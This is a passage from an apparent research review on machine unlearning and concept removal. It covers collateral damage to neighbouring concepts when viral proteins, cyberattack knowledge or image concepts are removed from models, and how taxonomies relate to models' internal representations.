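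With all viruses removed, the damage was almost entirely limited to viral proteins. The largest model's error on them rose by 0.173 nats, a perplexity increase of about 19 per cent. On non-viral proteins, the error changed by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size. Two other tests showed the same pattern. The largest model's predictions of how mutations affect a protein became less accurate for viral proteins, where their average correlation with laboratory results fell by 0.124, and barely changed for the rest. Precision in predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds fell by 2.8 percentage points for viral proteins and rose by 0.6 for others.

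Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. In the smallest, it raised the error on viral proteins by only 0.006 nats. The effect grew because larger unfiltered models learned much more about viruses, while larger filtered ones improved less. The effect was also reversible.

Comparing virus families is the most useful way to judge narrowness here. Maiwald and colleagues used models with 650 million parameters and the two narrowest filters to compare families that a filter had removed with families it had left in. The damage was largely confined to the removed families. Performance also fell on a few retained families, but most of these had too few test sequences for reliable estimates. The target's relatives in the taxonomy, in this case other virus families, were therefore largely unharmed, whereas edits to image generators often damaged related breeds and species.

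This is good evidence for a narrow effect, but the team trained each model only once. The comparison also pools all retained families, so it doesn't show whether the closest relatives of the removed families fared worse than the others.

The non-viral score could also miss some local damage, because it is an average over a random sample of 3,000 proteins. The fourth filter's figures imply that roughly 4 per cent of non-viral sequences, about 1.9 million, resemble viral ones. If the error on those sequences rose by 0.1 nats, the average would rise by only 0.004 nats, well within the range that the team treats as no change.

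Removing those similar proteins as well as the viruses raised the largest model's extra error on viral proteins from 0.173 to about 0.26 nats, so some of what the model learned about viruses evidently came from organisms outside the virus branch. Within the branch, relatives left in the training data also preserved some of the target knowledge. In the 650-million-parameter models, the widest filter raised the error on one group of human-infecting viruses by 0.098 nats more than the narrowest filter did, although the narrowest had already removed every family in that group. Filtering along a taxonomic border therefore leaves some of the target knowledge in the model.

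Widening the filter still had diminishing returns. At that size, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the average error on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much (by 0.161 nats, compared with 0.102).

### Uneven removal inside the target

A classification can also divide the target into parts, which shows whether a removal affected every part. The protein study sorted its viral test proteins into five non-overlapping groups. The table shows how removing all viruses affected each group in the 650-million-parameter models.

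| Viral proteins tested | Rise in error (nats) | Share of total damage |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses of bacteria, and unclassified | 0.029 | 6.5% |
| Other viruses that infect eukaryotes but not humans | 0.027 | 6.2% |
| Human-infecting, not on a control list | 0.361 | 81.6% |
| On a biosecurity control list, except influenza A | 0.070 | 5.3% |
| Influenza A | 0.008 | 0.3% |

The filter had removed all five groups equally, but four fifths of the damage was in one group, which consists mostly of retroviruses. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5 per cent of the total damage among families with at least 20 test sequences. The unfiltered model was unusually good at retroviruses, with an error of 1.05 nats against 1.64 for its next best family, so its accuracy on them could fall further. Starting accuracy complicated the results for image generators in the same way.

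The experiment's design may partly explain why the effect was small for influenza A. To keep the tests fair, the team had removed near-copies of many influenza proteins from every training set, including the unfiltered one. The average for viral proteins is accurate, but it mostly describes retroviruses and gives very little information about the groups that a developer would worry about most.

In *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about cybersecurity. They divide knowledge of cyberattacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers behave. It lists tactics, which are attackers' aims, such as reconnaissance or avoiding detection, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them.

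The UNCD-Cyber benchmark covers 13 tactics. About 26,000 easy questions each test one of 100 techniques, and 8,000 harder questions describe scenarios that involve about two techniques on average. GPT-4o wrote the questions and seven doctoral students checked them.

Since a wrong answer to a scenario question doesn't show which technique the model lacks, the team borrowed a method from educational testing called cognitive diagnosis. It treats each version of a model as a student and estimates the chance that student i answers question j correctly:

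$$\hat{y}_{ij} = \sigma\big(f\big((\theta_i - \beta_j)\odot Q_j\big)\big)$$

θ_i lists the student's mastery of each concept, and β_j lists the question's difficulty on each. Q_j contains a 1 for every concept the question tests and a 0 otherwise, so multiplying by it leaves only the relevant concepts. The function f rises with mastery, and σ turns the result into a probability. Fitting the model to thousands of right and wrong answers gives an estimate of mastery for each concept. In the main results, the concepts are the 13 tactics.

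Lang and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Gradient ascent and NPO lowered overall accuracy by similar amounts, but the diagnosis showed that knowledge of reconnaissance and of avoiding detection persisted. When the team added ordinary training on retained text to each method, NPO reduced knowledge of all the tactics fairly evenly, while gradient ascent disproportionately reduced knowledge of how attackers control compromised machines.

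The statistical model may add less than the division into tactics. Averaged over all tactics, estimated mastery correlated with plain accuracy at 0.93, although the reported p-value of 0.03 is weak for such a high correlation, so the correlation must rest on a handful of comparisons. Each easy question tests one technique, so scoring each tactic separately would presumably have shown much of the same unevenness on those questions.

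ATT&CK doesn't provide a scale of distance here, because its techniques are ways of carrying out tactics, not kinds of tactic, and the tactics are all parts of an attack, with none closer to harmless knowledge than the others. The catalogue also contains only material the model should forget, so testing on it can reveal leakage but not collateral damage. To test what the model should retain, the team used four areas of ordinary computer science from a different benchmark, along with MMLU.

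The choice of training data sharpened the separation further. GPT-4o rated reports from 0 to 5 for their relevance to attacks. The team put only reports rated 5 in the forget set and only those rated below 2 in the retain set, and discarded those in between.

### Groups without distances

None of these six studies plots damage against the number of links between concepts in a hierarchy such as the Gene Ontology, ChEBI or MeSH. RippleBench and the studies of image models don't either. RippleBench uses text similarity, and the image studies use WordNet mainly to choose and group classes. The table shows how coarse the groups in the six studies are.

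| Study | Source of the boundaries | Target | Groups scored outside the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Stickland | Wikipedia categories | biology | all other MMLU subjects |
| Shilov and colleagues | Wikipedia's 64 topics | biology | three adjacent topics; general knowledge |
| Rathi and Radford | a written list of medical topics | medicine | biology; other science; everything else |
| O'Brien and colleagues | biology papers sorted for WMDP; MMLU subjects | text related to biological threats | school and college biology; 53 other subjects |
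| Maiwald and colleagues | NCBI Taxonomy and host records | viral proteins | retained virus families; non-viral proteins |
| Lang and colleagues | MITRE ATT&CK | cyberattacks | computer science; MMLU |

Results differ among studies that include both a near and a far group. Removing biology articles from a model's Wikipedia training data made it worse at medicine, chemistry and earth science but not at history, which is consistent with damage falling with distance. Removing some virus families, however, hardly affected the others. This may be because medical articles often explain some biology, so deleting biology removes text that would have helped with medicine, while one virus family's proteins may teach a model little about another's. None of these groupings shows whether a subject label also captures what is hazardous.

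Of the six studies, only the protein study had a formal taxonomy with several levels on both sides of its boundary, and it didn't use those levels to measure distance.

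## Why is damage concentrated near the target, and can it be avoided?

Most of the experiments so far found the heaviest damage close to the target. The same pattern appears even in linear regression, where a short calculation explains it. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) analyzes this case by comparing an unlearned model's predictions with those of a model retrained without the deleted data.

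### One forgotten point

A linear model multiplies an example's features x by its weights θ and adds up the results, which gives the prediction x·θ. Suppose it has to forget one example with features x_f and correct value y_f. Gradient ascent takes steps of size η that increase the squared error on this example:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + 2\eta\,(x_f\cdot\theta_t - y_f)\,x_f$$

Every step adds a multiple of x_f to the weights, so the prediction for a retained example x_q changes in proportion to x_q·x_f. The prediction doesn't change if x_q is at right angles to x_f.

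For example, let x_f be (1, 0), the weights (2, 1) and the correct value 1.9, so the model predicts 2 and the error is 0.1. With η = 0.5, each step doubles the error. After three steps, the error is 0.8 and the weights are (2.7, 1). Only the first weight has changed, because the second entry of x_f is 0.

| Retained example | Alignment with x_f | Prediction before | Prediction after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
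| near: (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 2.20 | 2.76 | 0.56 |
| far: (0.2, 0.98) | 0.2 | 1.38 | 1.52 | 0.14 |

The near example moves four times as far as the far one, which means 16 times as much in squared error.

The general result has the same form. If the data follow a linear rule plus noise of variance σ², then after T steps the expected squared error on a retained example exceeds that of a retrained model by

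$$\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2\,c\,\sigma^2 + O_p(1/n), \qquad c = \frac{(g^T-1)^2}{\|x_f\|^4}$$

The factor g is how much each step multiplies the error on the forgotten example. It equals 1 + 2η‖x_f‖², which is 2 in the small example. The correction term O_p(1/n) shrinks as the number of training examples n grows. Retraining hardly affects the result, since deleting one example out of many barely changes the fit. In the small example c is 49, so the extra error is about 31σ² for the near point and 2σ² for the far one. Doubling the number of steps to six would raise c to 3,969, so damage depends heavily on when training stops.

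Because the formula squares the alignment, an example pointing the opposite way, such as (−0.8, 0.6), is damaged as much as the near one, even though it would be at the far end of a scale from most to least similar. When two vectors have the same length, the formula also gives the same damage whichever one is removed, so alignment alone can't explain why removing tigers hurt lions much more than removing lions hurt tigers.

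### What retain training repairs

Many methods replace the forgotten examples' labels with random ones instead of raising the error directly. Dolgova and Stich analysed this for logistic regression, which turns a score x·θ into a probability. The damage to a retained example depends on its alignment with the forgotten example or, when there are several, on how much of it lies in the space they span.

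The usual remedy is to keep training on retained data during unlearning. In their analysis, this fully restores the scores of retained training examples but not those of new examples near the forgotten ones. Suppose the only retained example is (0.8, 0.6), with a score of 1, and the forgotten one is again (1, 0). A model trained only on the retained example would have weights (0.8, 0.6), the smallest that fit it, and would give a new example halfway between the two, (0.9, 0.3), a score of 0.9. Unlearning with random labels pulls the forgotten example's score to 0, while training on the retained example keeps its score at 1. The new example then scores 0.5.

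A test on the retained training examples would therefore show no damage, even though a new example nearby has lost almost half its score. This is a mathematical reason to test retention on examples the method never trained on.

### Half the couches

Real networks are not linear, so the calculation is only a guide to them. Dolgova and Stich deleted the digit 9 from a classifier of handwritten digits. Whether they used gradient ascent or random labels, the digits whose internal representations were closest to those of 9 lost the most accuracy relative to retraining.

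In their main experiment, they deleted half the pictures of couches from CIFAR-100. A model retrained without those pictures still recognises many of them, because it has learned from the other half. Unlearning therefore succeeds when accuracy on the deleted pictures matches the retrained model's, rather than when it falls to zero. Influence unlearning, in the last row, estimates how the deleted examples affected the weights and subtracts that effect. All figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

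| Model | Deleted couches | Retained couches | New couches | All retained images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 47.4 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 99.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 98.6 |
| Random labels | 73.2 | 88.2 | 50.2 | 94.6 |
| Influence unlearning | 70.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 | 99.6 |

After gradient ascent, the model did about equally well on the couches it was meant to forget and those it was meant to keep, so it had evidently become worse at couches in general. But its average over all retained images fell by only 1.3 points.

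The random-label model fits the pattern less well. It lost more on retained couches than on other retained images, but recognised new couches as often as the retrained model did.

A shared label, and not only closeness, could explain the damage here. The deleted and retained couches have the same label, so the model may simply use that label less. The dogs and other mammals in Cheng and colleagues' work also shared a label. The digit experiment avoids this problem because each digit has its own label.

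### A lower limit on the damage

If damage spreads through shared representations, removing a concept thoroughly may require harming whatever overlaps with it. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) expresses this idea as an inequality for image generators.

They record a generator's activations at one layer and one step of generation. The region of "horse" is the set of activations from all prompts that produce a horse, widened by a small radius. The inequality uses four quantities:

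- κ, the entanglement coefficient, is the share of the target's region that also lies in the region of some other concept. It runs from 0 to 1.
- ε is the highest chance, over all possible prompts, that the edited model still draws the target.
- γ is a ceiling on how far the edit moves activations, on average, for prompts about other concepts.
- L is the most that the chance of drawing a concept can change per unit of movement in the activations.

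The argument has two steps. A prompt that used to produce a horse must now do so with a chance of at most ε. The chance has fallen by at least 1 − ε, so the activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. If a share κ of the prompts for other concepts have activations in the overlap, and those activations move as well, the average movement is at least κ times as large:

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

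Wang and colleagues estimate L at about 0.174. With κ = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, γ must be at least 4.4. Allowing the horse to appear half the time (ε = 0.5) lowers that minimum to 2.3. A target with κ = 0.27 would lower it to 1.5 with ε still at 0.05. If κ is above zero, no method can remove the target completely and leave its neighbours completely undisturbed.

The inequality depends on assumptions that vary in strength. The limit L has to hold between the original and the edited model, but the team checked it only by changing prompts in the original model. The proof also assumes that nearby activations move together. A donkey prompt in the overlap region produces a donkey, so the definition of removal doesn't require the edit to affect it.

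The weakest assumption is that at least a share κ of all other prompts fall in the overlap. κ measures how much of the horse region other concepts cover, which can be large even when few of the other prompts fall in that region. If a generator knows 1,000 other concepts and seven overlap with "horse", at most 0.7 per cent of the other prompts can fall in the overlap, even if κ is 0.8. The stated bound would then be more than 100 times too high as an average over all other concepts, though it might still be reasonable for close relatives alone.

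Finally, γ measures how far activations move inside the network, not how good the pictures are. L limits how much a given movement can change the picture but sets no minimum, so an activation could move a long way and still produce a good picture of a donkey. The theorem makes a trade-off plausible for closely related concepts, but experiments are needed to show whether the pictures get worse.

### Thirteen methods

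Wang and colleagues tested 13 removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with dog, bear, horse, cat and castle as targets. They prompted the model for each target both by name and indirectly, by describing its usual surroundings, such as a jockey at a racetrack for the horse. They also prompted it for the target's neighbours and for unrelated concepts such as a cactus.

The table shows seven of the methods. STEREO searches for inputs that bring the target back and suppresses everything they have in common. SEOT, SAFREE and SLD leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model generates a picture. The first two numeric columns give percentages of pictures, and the last two give accuracy as a percentage of the unedited model's.

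| Method | Direct prompts: target gone | Indirect prompts: target appears | Neighbours kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0 | 58.7 | 100 | 100 |
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 8.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 | 89.1 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
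| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

On average across targets, no method removed the target from more than 90 per cent of direct prompts while keeping more than 80 per cent of the neighbours. TRUST, which retrains only the parts of the network most associated with the target, came closest, removing the target from 94.2 per cent of direct prompts and keeping 76.4 per cent of the neighbours. SEOT's average leakage was 24.5 per cent, less than half the unedited model's, but it did not reduce leakage for dogs, where the target appeared in 30 per cent of indirect prompts with SEOT and 27 per cent without it.

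The results support a trade-off between removing the target and preserving its neighbours, but they also show that much of the damage is avoidable. SLD leaked less than STEREO on indirect prompts, did nearly as well on direct ones, and preserved over three times as much of the neighbouring concepts. Thorough removal therefore doesn't require the extra damage STEREO caused.

For STEREO, damage increased with κ without exception. It kept 32.0 per cent of the neighbours when the target was castle (κ = 0.27), 27.6 per cent for cat, 14.7 for horse, 13.8 for bear and 1.8 for dog (κ = 0.89).

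Wang and colleagues also measured how far neighbours' activations moved. If STEREO operated exactly at the bound, those movements would imply the same L for every target. With κ from a different layer than the movements, the implied values lie within 8 per cent of one another. That agreement is weak evidence for the formula, because the values differ by more than a factor of three when κ comes from the team's own estimates for the layer where they measured movement.

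### When a neighbour is a kind of the target

The bound treats every other concept as something to preserve, including "labrador" when the target is "dog". To find neighbours, Wang and colleagues took ten related candidates for each target and kept those whose activations were closest on average. For "dog", they kept puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever. A taxonomy would put all five inside the target, because they are all dogs. The candidates also included foxes, coyotes, jackals, dingoes and hyenas, but none was close enough to be kept.

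They later added five targets and tested them with four of the methods. The table groups the neighbours of all ten targets by whether each neighbour is a kind of its target.

| Target | Estimated κ | Neighbours that are kinds of the target | Other neighbours | Neighbours kept by STEREO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| castle | 0.27 | 0 of 6 | fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral | 32.0 |
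| snake | 0.37 | 7 of 7 | none | 25.1 |
| fish | 0.52 | 8 of 8 | none | 23.2 |
| tree | 0.63 | 6 of 6 | none | 26.6 |
| butterfly | 0.66 | 5 of 7 | moth, dragonfly | 19.2 |
| cat | 0.77 | 1 of 5 | lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah | 27.6 |
| horse | 0.81 | 4 of 7 | donkey, zebra, mule | 14.7 |
| bear | 0.82 | 4 of 5 | koala | 13.8 |
| car | 0.83 | 6 of 7 | van | 16.0 |
| dog | 0.89 | 5 of 5 | none | 1.8 |

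A few entries are debatable. The count for bears includes "cub", the count for cats depends on "cat" meaning the domestic animal, and a mule is half horse. By this count, 46 of the 63 neighbours are kinds of the target.

After STEREO removed "dog", the model could hardly draw a labrador or a beagle, which is presumably what a person who wanted dogs removed would expect. Wang and colleagues call ESD's result for dogs a good compromise because it kept 93.5 per cent of the neighbours. But those neighbours are puppies and breeds, which a taxonomy places under "dog", so the same figure means that ESD left nearly all of them in place.

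Snake is an even clearer case. ESD removed "snake" from 97.9 per cent of direct prompts and kept 81.3 per cent of the neighbours, all of which are snakes. This was one of only three results for individual targets to pass both of the team's thresholds. A model that no longer draws a snake when prompted for one but still draws cobras and pythons has the same leakage that Saha and colleagues found with vehicles and cars. For SAFREE, some of the measured damage was intentional, because the list of terms to remove for each target included sub-breeds.

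Among the five original targets, the share of neighbours that are kinds of the target rises in the same order as κ, from castle to dog. The perfect match between κ and STEREO's damage could therefore reflect correct removal as easily as entanglement. The five added targets help separate these two explanations. Across all ten, the rank correlation with neighbours kept is about −0.8 for κ but only about −0.3 for the share of kinds. Overlap thus predicts which concepts disappear with the target, whether or not they should be removed.

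Some of STEREO's damage is certainly collateral. None of castle's neighbours is a kind of castle, and the model lost about two thirds of its accuracy on them. For horses, even if the pony, mare, stallion and foal had vanished completely, the donkey, zebra and mule could have kept at most 34 per cent on average. The same calculation gives at most 35 per cent for the lynx, leopard, tiger and cheetah. For dogs, a wider score covers all ten candidates and the unrelated concepts, and it fell from 78.9 to 4.8 per cent, so the wild relatives must have suffered too. (That figure is hard to square with the 64 per cent kept on the unrelated concepts, which belong to the same pool.)

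The estimates of κ have the same problem. The full list covers 81 per cent of the horse region, but mares, which are themselves horses, cover 78 per cent alone. Donkeys cover 41 per cent, zebras 30 per cent and mules 22 per cent. The entanglement between horses and other animals, which is what matters for collateral damage, therefore lies between 0.41 and 0.81.

### Changing the model

κ is a property of one model, not a fixed fact about two concepts. For castle it was 0.27 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.72 in the newer SDXL. If training determines how much two subjects overlap, different training could reduce the overlap and with it the damage.

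*ICED* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect damage to be concentrated near the target. It treats an image's CLIP representation as a weighted sum of concepts. Deleting the target's part changes the score for any other concept by at most the deleted weight times the largest overlap between that concept and the deleted ones. With a weight of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.1, the change is at most 0.05. This is an upper limit on damage, whereas Wang and colleagues derive a lower limit. Both limits shrink as overlap decreases. The upper limit applies to exact deletion, which ICED only approximates by further training. In tests that removed one subclass from each of 17 superclasses and kept three siblings, Lin and colleagues report a better balance between removal and retention than seven other methods.

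*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) reports the most direct experimental test, which used six language models of 254 million parameters trained on the same Wikipedia text. The paper applied the selective gradient masking of Shilov and colleagues, which confines biology to a small part of the network, for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of training. That part wasn't deleted afterwards, because the masking was meant only to separate biology from other subjects. Three measures of the distance between the models' representations confirmed that it did.

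They then applied the same three unlearning methods, WGA, WDR and RMU, to every model. WGA is a form of gradient ascent that concentrates on the words a model predicts most confidently. WDR trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their original values. The team compared the models at the point where the error on biology had risen by 0.4 nats, which is a perplexity increase of about 49 per cent.

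| Method | Damage to other subjects, most entangled model compared with the least entangled | Damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times as high | about 4 times as high |
| WDR | about 1.3 times as high, error ranges overlap | same order, error ranges overlap |
| RMU | about 4 times as high | no clear order |

The data and algorithms were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the models. The evidence is strongest for WGA. RMU did so little damage to any model that its fourfold difference is small in absolute terms, and the models showed no visible order on the adjacent subjects, which matter most for a ripple curve.

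Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed more than entanglement. One candidate is where the knowledge is stored, because the masking also gathers biology into the reserved part of the network. A method could do less damage simply because the knowledge is in one place. The approach also requires developers to choose the target before training, so they can't use it on an existing model.

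### Protecting the nearest examples

Once a model is trained, a developer can change only the unlearning method. Dolgova and Stich trace much of the damage to the random labels, which contradict what a retrained model would predict. They therefore train a small "teacher" network on the 1,000 retained images most similar to the deleted ones, and use its predictions for the deleted images in place of random labels.

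The teacher recognised 47.9 per cent of the deleted couches, close to the retrained model's 47.4. The unlearned model recognised 53.4 per cent of deleted couches, 97.4 per cent of retained ones and 43.0 per cent of new ones. This was much closer to retraining than gradient ascent came, though nearly 7 points below it on new couches. Choosing nearby images was essential. A teacher trained on randomly chosen images recognised almost none of the deleted couches, and accuracy on new couches fell to 37.6 per cent.

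A simpler measure is to train more often on the retained examples closest to the target. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, call this adaptive neighbourhood sampling. They sort the retained examples by how close their internal representations are to those of the forget set, and draw each example with a probability proportional to

$$w = 1 + \beta\,\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\text{rank}}{\lceil \alpha N\rceil}\right)$$

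Here N is the number of retained examples, α is the fraction that gets extra weight, and β sets how large that extra weight is. For example, with 1,000 examples, α = 0.2 and β = 2, the closest example would get a weight of almost 3, the hundredth closest a weight of 2, and everything from the two-hundredth onwards a weight of 1.

They tested this on Llama-3-8B as the last of three additions to an existing method called RULE. They used two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, and evaluated with RWKU, the benchmark that scores facts close to its targets. The scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how much of the expected answer appears in the model's answer.

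| Algorithm | Sampling | Neighbouring facts | Target facts, average | Target facts, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | uniform | 61.6 | 24.0 | 26.8 |
| PPO | weighted | 67.7 | 23.7 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | uniform | 65.3 | 22.1 | 31.5 |
| GRPO | weighted | 71.1 | 22.6 | 34.0 |

The original model scored 87.6 on neighbouring facts, so the extra weight recovered about a quarter of the loss, while the average score on the target hardly changed. With GRPO, the complete method kept about as much neighbouring knowledge as plain RULE (71.1 against 71.9) but revealed much less of the target (22.6 against 32.5). RULE therefore did more damage than it had to for the amount it removed. Peleg and colleagues' finer training data improved both forgetting and retention for most of the methods they tried, so those methods had also done avoidable damage.

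The last column shows that, with both algorithms, protecting the neighbours made it easier for adversarial prompts to extract the target, by 5.7 points with PPO and 2.5 with GRPO. The average stayed level because ordinary questions revealed less. Xu and colleagues don't discuss the rise in adversarial extraction, which may be partly chance, but a trade-off between protecting the neighbours and thoroughly removing the target would also produce it.

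## Does distance in a taxonomy match closeness inside a model?

In the experiments on entanglement, removing a concept damaged the concepts that overlapped most with it inside the model. Distance in a taxonomy can predict this damage only if concepts that are close in the taxonomy are also close in the model. On average, this is true for common nouns. The match is good enough to distinguish families of concepts, but it is much less reliable for ranking concepts within a family by closeness.

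### A parent plus something new

Kiho Park and colleagues made an influential proposal in 2025 about how language models represent hierarchies. As Nava and Wyart describe the proposal in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), each concept has a direction in the model's internal space. Moving along that direction should make the model more likely to express the concept without changing anything unrelated. For example, steering from "bird" to "fish" should change the kind of animal but not whether it is an animal. The vector for "bird" should therefore equal the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular vector that specifies the kind of animal.

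A short calculation shows what this would mean for measuring distance. Suppose every link in the tree added a step of the same length, at right angles to all the other steps. Two concepts would then share exactly the steps that lead from the root to their lowest common ancestor m, and the cosine similarity of their vectors would be

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\text{depth}(m)}{\sqrt{\text{depth}(a)\,\text{depth}(b)}}$$

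For two concepts at the same depth, this equals their Wu–Palmer similarity. Magnesium and iron would score 5/6, or 0.83, by both measures. Iron and desk, which are at different depths, would score 0.14, compared with a Wu–Palmer similarity of 0.13. In such a model, the tree would predict overlap almost perfectly. Real models are less regular, and Park and colleagues tested only the angle between a concept's refinement and its direct parent.

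### What word counts predict

Nava and Wyart argue that much of this geometry comes from how often words appear near one another in text. They start with word2vec, an older method that represents each word as a list of numbers. Those numbers depend on a matrix of word co-occurrence:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\frac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

P_i is the frequency of word i, and P_ij is how often words i and j appear within the same short stretch of text. M is 0 if the two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and it rises towards 2 as they appear together more often.

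The argument has four steps.

1. Words that are closer in WordNet tend to co-occur more. Nava and Wyart assume that M depends only on the number of links d between two words, and they fit the curve f(d) = 1.967·e^(−1.235d) to the averages.
2. In a symmetrical tree, swapping the two branches below any concept leaves all distances unchanged. The matrix's eigenvectors, which are its main independent patterns, can therefore take only two forms. Some vary only with depth, and the others contrast the two branches below one concept.
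3. The leading contrast between two large branches has an eigenvalue at least as high as the leading contrast between two smaller ones, so it accounts for at least as much of the matrix.
4. Word2vec keeps the patterns with the highest eigenvalues, so it captures broad distinctions before fine ones.

Their example is a taxonomy in which "organism" divides into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. With the fitted curve, the contrast between plants and animals has an eigenvalue of about 2.7, while the contrasts between flowers and trees and between birds and fish each have an eigenvalue of about 1.8.

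Nava and Wyart tested the prediction by sampling many trees of 15 words from WordNet and comparing the predicted patterns with those in word2vec. They did the same with Gemma 2B, an open language model from Google, using its unembedding vectors, the lists of numbers with which it scores each possible next token. Both models matched the prediction substantially better than they did after the words were shuffled. The right angles that Park and colleagues proposed also appeared approximately, both in Gemma and in vectors built from the fitted curve alone. Nava and Wyart conclude that a model can develop this geometry without a special mechanism for hierarchy.

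This is good evidence that WordNet's structure exists in language models, at least in easy cases. The test used only single-token nouns without competing senses, in small, perfectly regular trees. It also covered only the unembedding vectors, not the layers where the model does most of its processing.

The fitted curve also falls steeply, as the table shows.

| Links between two words | Fitted value of M | Co-occurrence compared with chance |
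|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 1.80 times |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.01 times |

Two words three links apart appear together only about 5 per cent more often than chance. Nava and Wyart skipped unsuitable words when they built their tree, so one of these links can span several in WordNet. If damage from a removal depends on the same statistics, a ripple curve should fall quickly over the first few links and then become nearly flat. Nava and Wyart didn't study removals, so this is an inference, but it would fit the sudden drops in several of the image experiments.

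The theory also explains why a taxonomy can fail to predict which concepts a removal will damage. Dogs and leashes presumably appear together in text far more often than their positions in WordNet would suggest. If co-occurrence shapes the model, the two concepts should be close inside it. Nava and Wyart treat such pairs as fluctuations around the average and leave them out of the main derivation, but removing one concept in a pair would still affect the other.

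### Finding the parent from the child

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchy in the intermediate layers and included names longer than one token. They gave a model prompts such as "Tokyo is part of" and used a single linear map to approximate the step from "Tokyo" in an earlier layer to "Japan" in a later one. Running the map backwards gives a direction that marks things belonging to Japan. To find the parent of a new place, they chose the direction that best matched the model's activations for that place.

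They used this method in two tests. The decoding test checks whether the best-matching direction belongs to the correct parent. The steering test changes the activations, for instance by subtracting the direction for France from "Paris" and adding the one for Germany, and checks whether Germany becomes the more likely answer. They tested each method on branches of the hierarchy not used for training. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

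The table gives the lowest and highest success rates over four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, in per cent.

| Domain | Correct parent decoded | Successful steering |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 90–98 | 46–75 |
| Persons | 85–92 | 25–69 |
| Organisms | 75–90 | 12–65 |
| Locations | 70–77 | 55–65 |
| Research topics | 53–69 | 12–19 |

When the team shuffled the parent labels within each domain and level, decoding accuracy fell from 74–84 per cent to below 2 per cent. The directions therefore capture individual parents, not just the difference between general and specific concepts. Random directions rarely steered the model successfully.

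The results may look somewhat better than they would on an ordinary list of concepts, because Sakata and colleagues kept only relations that the model already answered correctly. There were still errors. For example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans at one level but put it among the fish at the next.

The gap between decoding a hierarchy and steering with it matters more for unlearning and suppression. In Qwen3 14B, the method found the correct parent for 80 per cent of organisms but could steer only 12 per cent. So a hierarchy can be readable from a model's activations even when the directions that reveal it have little effect on its answers. Unlearning and suppression change behaviour, so decoding a hierarchy is weak evidence that the damage will follow it. Research topics did worst on both tests, which is a reason to be cautious about using a classification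 of sciences to predict damage.

Sakata and colleagues also found that each domain occupies its own low-dimensional part of the model's internal space, although the arrangement is similar from one part to the next. A distance of two links may therefore represent quite different amounts of overlap among animals than among companies. This supports comparing distances within one domain more than combining all domains in one curve, though the team didn't measure damage.

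They also edited the link between a concept and its direct parent, then checked the models' answers about higher ancestors. Some answers changed or stayed fixed as the hierarchy required, but success varied between models and domains, so changing one link doesn't reliably update the rest of the chain.

### A feature that misses its own subclasses

Sparse autoencoders split a model's activations into separate features, so they should be a convenient way to look for a taxonomy inside the model. Ideally, an "animal" feature would be active for every animal, and a "dog" feature would also be active whenever the animal is a dog. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that features often don't behave this way, even for something as simple as the first letter of a word.

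One autoencoder for the model Gemma-2-2B had a feature that was active on most words starting with S. It stayed off for "short", although the model could spell the word. A feature specific to "short" was active instead and carried the information about the first letter. It pointed about a fifth as strongly towards "starts with S" as the general feature did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. When the team removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer.

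Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the narrow feature has absorbed part of the broad one. It happens because training rewards sparse autoencoders for using few features at a time. Since "short" always starts with S, one active feature can represent both the word and its first letter, and the reconstruction is the same as with two.

The team confirmed this with artificial data that contained four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. They then made one feature occur only with a broader one, and the autoencoder's version of the broad feature switched off whenever the narrow one was present. The narrow feature accompanied a fifth of the broad feature's occurrences, so the autoencoder's version missed that fifth. The team also found absorption in every one of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested on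 real language models.

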